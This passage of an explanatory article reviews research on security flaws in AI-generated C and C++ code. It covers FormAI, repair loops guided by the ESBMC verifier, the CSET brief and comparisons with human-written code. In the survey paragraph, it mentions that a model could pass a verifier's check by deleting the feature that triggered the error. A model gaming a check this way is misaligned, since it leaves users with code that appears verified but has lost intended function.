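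The researchers also advise against relying on asking a model for secure code. They cite, among other evidence, GPT-4's attempts to repair the program that adds two numbers. They add that completion tools such as GitHub Copilot suggest code while the programmer types, so the programmer can ask for secure code only in a comment. They believe the underlying problem will remain until developers train the models to write secure code.

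Asking for secure code is sometimes impractical with completion tools, but other evidence suggests that it helps somewhat. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, cite an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote 21 programs in five languages. Only five were secure at first. Another seven became secure after the researchers specifically prompted the model to correct them, which left nine insecure.

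Showing the model good code may not help much either. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) gave three models two clean, human-written solutions before each of 100 programming tasks. The share of programs with an error at run time fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Repair guided by a verifier

Cordeiro has worked on a different remedy, in which a verifier tells the language model exactly what is wrong. Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A New Era in Software Security*, a paper that he co-wrote. Their tool, ESBMC-AI, works in a loop:

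1. ESBMC checks a C program. If it finds an error, it produces a counterexample with the line number and the type of error.
2. The tool sends the program and the counterexample to a language model and asks for a corrected version.
3. ESBMC checks the new version. If it still finds an error, the tool sends the new report to the model and tries again.

The 2023 version stopped after ten attempts. The researchers found that the model was likely to introduce new errors after four or five attempts. They tested it on short programs that GPT-3.5-turbo had written, and the same model repaired up to 80% of the buffer overflows and pointer errors within three rounds.

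One of their examples shows why the counterexample helps. A program cubes 77, which gives 456,533, and then squares the result. GPT-3.5 replied that the answer would fit into a 32-bit integer, although it is about a hundred times too large. When the researchers supplied ESBMC's report, the model recognised the overflow and switched to a larger type of integer. (They write that the model had at least multiplied correctly, but it hadn't: the square is 208,422,380,089, not 208,598,234,889.)

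Another example program contains a password in its source code and a function called MD5, the name of an old and insecure method of scrambling data, though the function does something else. GPT-3.5 flagged both but missed an arithmetic overflow. Given ESBMC's report, it fixed the overflow in two rounds. The repaired program passed verification but still contained the password and the misnamed function.

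The researchers later repeated the work with GPT-4o on programs from the first FormAI dataset. They checked 1,337 of the repairs by hand, because no tool can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing. Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues (2025) presented these results at a software testing conference in Ottawa:

| Error in the original program | Programs | Repaired | Reported rate |
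|---|---|---|---|
| Array index too high | 182 | 174 | 95.6% |
| Buffer overflow on fscanf (reads from a file) | 241 | 220 | 91.3% |
| Buffer overflow on scanf | 175 | 160 | 90.4% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86.5% |
| NULL pointer dereference | 229 | 184 | 80.4% |
| Arithmetic overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 70.3% |
| Memory never released | 187 | 91 | 48.7% |
| Array index too low | 117 | 48 | 41.0% |

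Overall, GPT-4o repaired 78% of these programs. The reported rates for scanf and addition are about a percentage point lower than those calculated from the counts, and the paper's text swaps the two array results. The repairs increased the programs' average complexity for every type of error, as one would expect if the model mostly added checks.

The most useful result is that GPT-4o repaired 80% to 90% of programs when it saw the output of the verifier, ESBMC, and 31% to 37% when it did not. This is good evidence that the counterexample helped, at least for GPT-4o and small programs.

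The success rates are less certain. ESBMC had ten seconds for each program and followed each loop for only one pass, so some repaired programs may contain errors that a deeper search would find. The doubt about the scanf label also applies, since a model can remove a false report without making the program harder to attack.

In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues caution that a passing repair shows only that the checked property no longer fails within the loop limit, not that the program does what its author intended. A model could pass ESBMC's check by deleting the feature that caused the error, which is why the manual checks matter.

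Another obstacle is the time and computing power that model checking takes, which is why Ji and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that professional developers would check all their code this way. Language models may reduce both. In one method that Dantas and colleagues describe, the model proposes a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. ESBMC checks the proposal and, if it holds, uses it to complete a proof by k-induction that would otherwise fail. Another system, Lemur, uses a language model to break a verification task into smaller steps. It solved 107 tasks from the annual verification competition, compared with 68 for ESBMC alone.

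Cordeiro and his colleagues have also applied the approach elsewhere. In *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024) studied the code that runs neural networks and built a test set of about 81,000 programs. In 2025, Dantas and colleagues from Manchester and the defence company Lockheed Martin combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ESBMC to check requirements written in structured English for nine control systems. The combination was right 46.5% of the time, and they describe it as a demonstration of feasibility, not a tool ready for use.

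Cordeiro co-founded VeriBee, which the survey lists as a conflict of interest. He has a professional and commercial stake in formal verification being the answer to insecure AI code. It would therefore be worth having an outside group repeat the comparison with and without ESBMC's output, preferably with newer models, which may need less help.

### Who should do the checking

Tihanyi and colleagues address their advice mainly to those who deploy the code. Ji and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argue that users should not be solely responsible for making sure the code is secure. Large companies already review code thoroughly, but small firms and individuals may lack the money for reviews or not think to do them. People also tend to trust the code an assistant gives them.

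Their November 2024 brief includes an experiment modelled on the first FormAI study. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Code Llama 7B, WizardCoder 7B and Mistral 7B with 67 requests for C code, which other researchers had designed to provoke common weaknesses. One request, for a function that copies a message into a 256-byte buffer, included the assurance that there is "plenty of room". ESBMC found errors in about 48% of the answers and passed about 30%. Most of the rest failed to compile or caused errors in the checker.

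Every model produced flawed code for at least 40% of the requests. GPT-3.5 had the most answers that passed, ahead of the more capable GPT-4, which fits the FormAI researchers' view that skill at coding does not guarantee secure code. But with only 67 answers per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference between those two models could be due to chance.

Ji and colleagues call their results a rough upper bound on how much insecure code models produce, since their requests were designed to invite mistakes. The FormAI-v2 figures don't fit that description, because neutral requests led to a higher failure rate of 62%. The gap between the two studies widens when only programs that ESBMC passed or failed are counted, with about 88% failing in FormAI-v2 and about 62% in the CSET test. The FormAI programs were complete and often read input from a user, whereas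 many of the CSET answers were short functions. That difference may have mattered more than whether the requests were designed to invite mistakes.

The brief's recommendations don't depend on the upper bound. Ji and colleagues recommend that AI developers remove known vulnerable code from training data and test their models for security as well as for working code. They also recommend that companies selling coding assistants build security checks into them, and that public leaderboards rank models on security too. They want the US agencies responsible for cybersecurity and technical standards to extend their existing "secure by design" guidance to these models, and they recommend the same security review for all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

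### Is the code worse than human code?

Mahmud and colleagues compared AI-written programs with human-written ones, which FormAI-v2 did not do, though they studied C++ rather than the closely related C. They collected 7,223 programs written by Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, and 1,695 written by people, for the same 851 programming contest tasks.

They checked the programs with ESBMC and several other tools, including sanitizers. Sanitizers are checks that a compiler adds to a program. They report memory errors and faulty arithmetic while the program runs on test inputs, so each report describes an error that actually happened.

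| Method | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers, among programs that ran a test | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| ESBMC, among programs it could decide | 56.9% | 60.1% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and for how many tests each program passed, the odds of a sanitizer report were 2.15 times as high for AI code as for human code. With ESBMC, however, the odds for AI code were 0.75 times those for human code.

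The two methods also flagged mostly different programs. Of the 1,817 programs that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 120, or about 7%. Much of this difference comes from how the methods work. ESBMC assumes that a user may enter anything, so it reported an overflow in one program for an input of about minus two billion, which no test contained. In another program, the sanitizers caught a counter that overflowed after more than two billion passes through a loop. ESBMC followed each loop for only ten passes, so it reported success. ESBMC also reached a verdict of passed or failed for only 39.9% of the programs.

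In discussing FormAI-v2, Mahmud and colleagues conclude that a high ESBMC rate "says little about AI-specific risk", because ESBMC flagged human programs at least as often as AI programs in their own data. This is a sound objection to reading the 62% as evidence that AI code is unusually bad, but it doesn't undermine the deployment advice, since AI code can need checking even if it is no worse than what people write.

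The sanitizer result has its own weakness, because the contest had already accepted the human solutions, while the models' programs were first attempts. About 75% of the human programs passed all the public tests, compared with 19% of the AI programs. Among programs that passed every test, sanitizers flagged more of the human ones (27 of 748) than the AI ones (14 of 764). The researchers adjusted for test results in their main estimate, but they could not fully remove the effect of this selection. Their comparison is most relevant to someone who uses a model's first answer without testing it.

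In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) studied 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. Four scanning tools flagged possible problems in 114 files, and a manual review confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of them, 31 written by GPT and 25 by the developers. The researchers conclude that GPT's code and the developers' code are about equally likely to be vulnerable, but that also depends on how much code each contributed, which these counts leave out.

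Dantas and colleagues argue that the models make the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as unchecked arithmetic and misused pointers. The sanitizer results mostly support this, but the proportions differ. Integer overflows were about eight times as common in the AI programs as in human code, and overflows of requested memory about ten times as common, while reading beyond the end of an array was more common in human code. Reviewers of AI code might reasonably check arithmetic and memory sizes first.

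### Newer models and the question of a trend

Belozerov and colleagues also tested whether models could find and fix the flaws. In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 and fixed 17. In September 2025 the researchers used a longer list of 56 flaws:

| Model | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 |

The improvement from just over half to about 80% is large, although the two rounds are not exactly comparable because the list changed. The result is encouraging for review by a second model, but it does not show that newer models write safer code, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the AI code in the collection. The researchers still recommend manual review and scanning tools, since the models sometimes gave wrong information with confidence.

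*Broken by Default* (April 2026) tested code from newer models and reported a vulnerability rate close to that of FormAI-v2. The researchers flagged 55.8% of 3,500 samples as vulnerable and used a solver to prove 1,055 of the findings. They run a security firm, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Unlike the FormAI researchers, they asked for security-critical code, so the similar percentages do not show that models failed to improve between 2024 and 2026.

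The same problem affects any attempt to line up the published rates by date:

| Study | Language | Requests | Method | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tihanyi and colleagues | C | Neutral, for small programs | ESBMC | 62% of all programs |
| Ji and colleagues | C | Designed to provoke flaws | ESBMC | 48% of all answers |
| Belozerov and colleagues | C, C++, C# | Real conversations | Scanners and manual review | About 2% of all pieces of code |
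| Mahmud and colleagues | C++ | Contest tasks | Sanitizers | 15.5% of AI programs that ran a test |

The lower rates after 2024 in the last column may reflect differences between the studies rather than much safer AI code. Mahmud and colleagues obtained 15.5% with one method and 56.9% with another from the same collection of AI programs, so the choice of method alone can produce a difference of that size. The programming language also affects the rates, because Python manages memory automatically and most of the errors that dominate FormAI-v2 can hardly occur in ordinary Python code. The denominators differ too, since some researchers count every answer and others count only those that a tool could process.

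Mahmud and colleagues ran the ESBMC checker twice with identical settings and got different verdicts for 537 programs, because the number of timeouts depends on how busy the computer is. Before they edited the code, ESBMC could not read 90% of the human-written programs, mostly because of a single line that contest programmers often put at the top.

To measure a trend, researchers would have to give old and new models the same tasks and check all the answers with the same versions of the same tools. Ideally, at least one of those tools would run the programs. Mahmud and colleagues have released their tasks and scripts for this purpose. Their results cover three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they make no claim about the leading commercial models.
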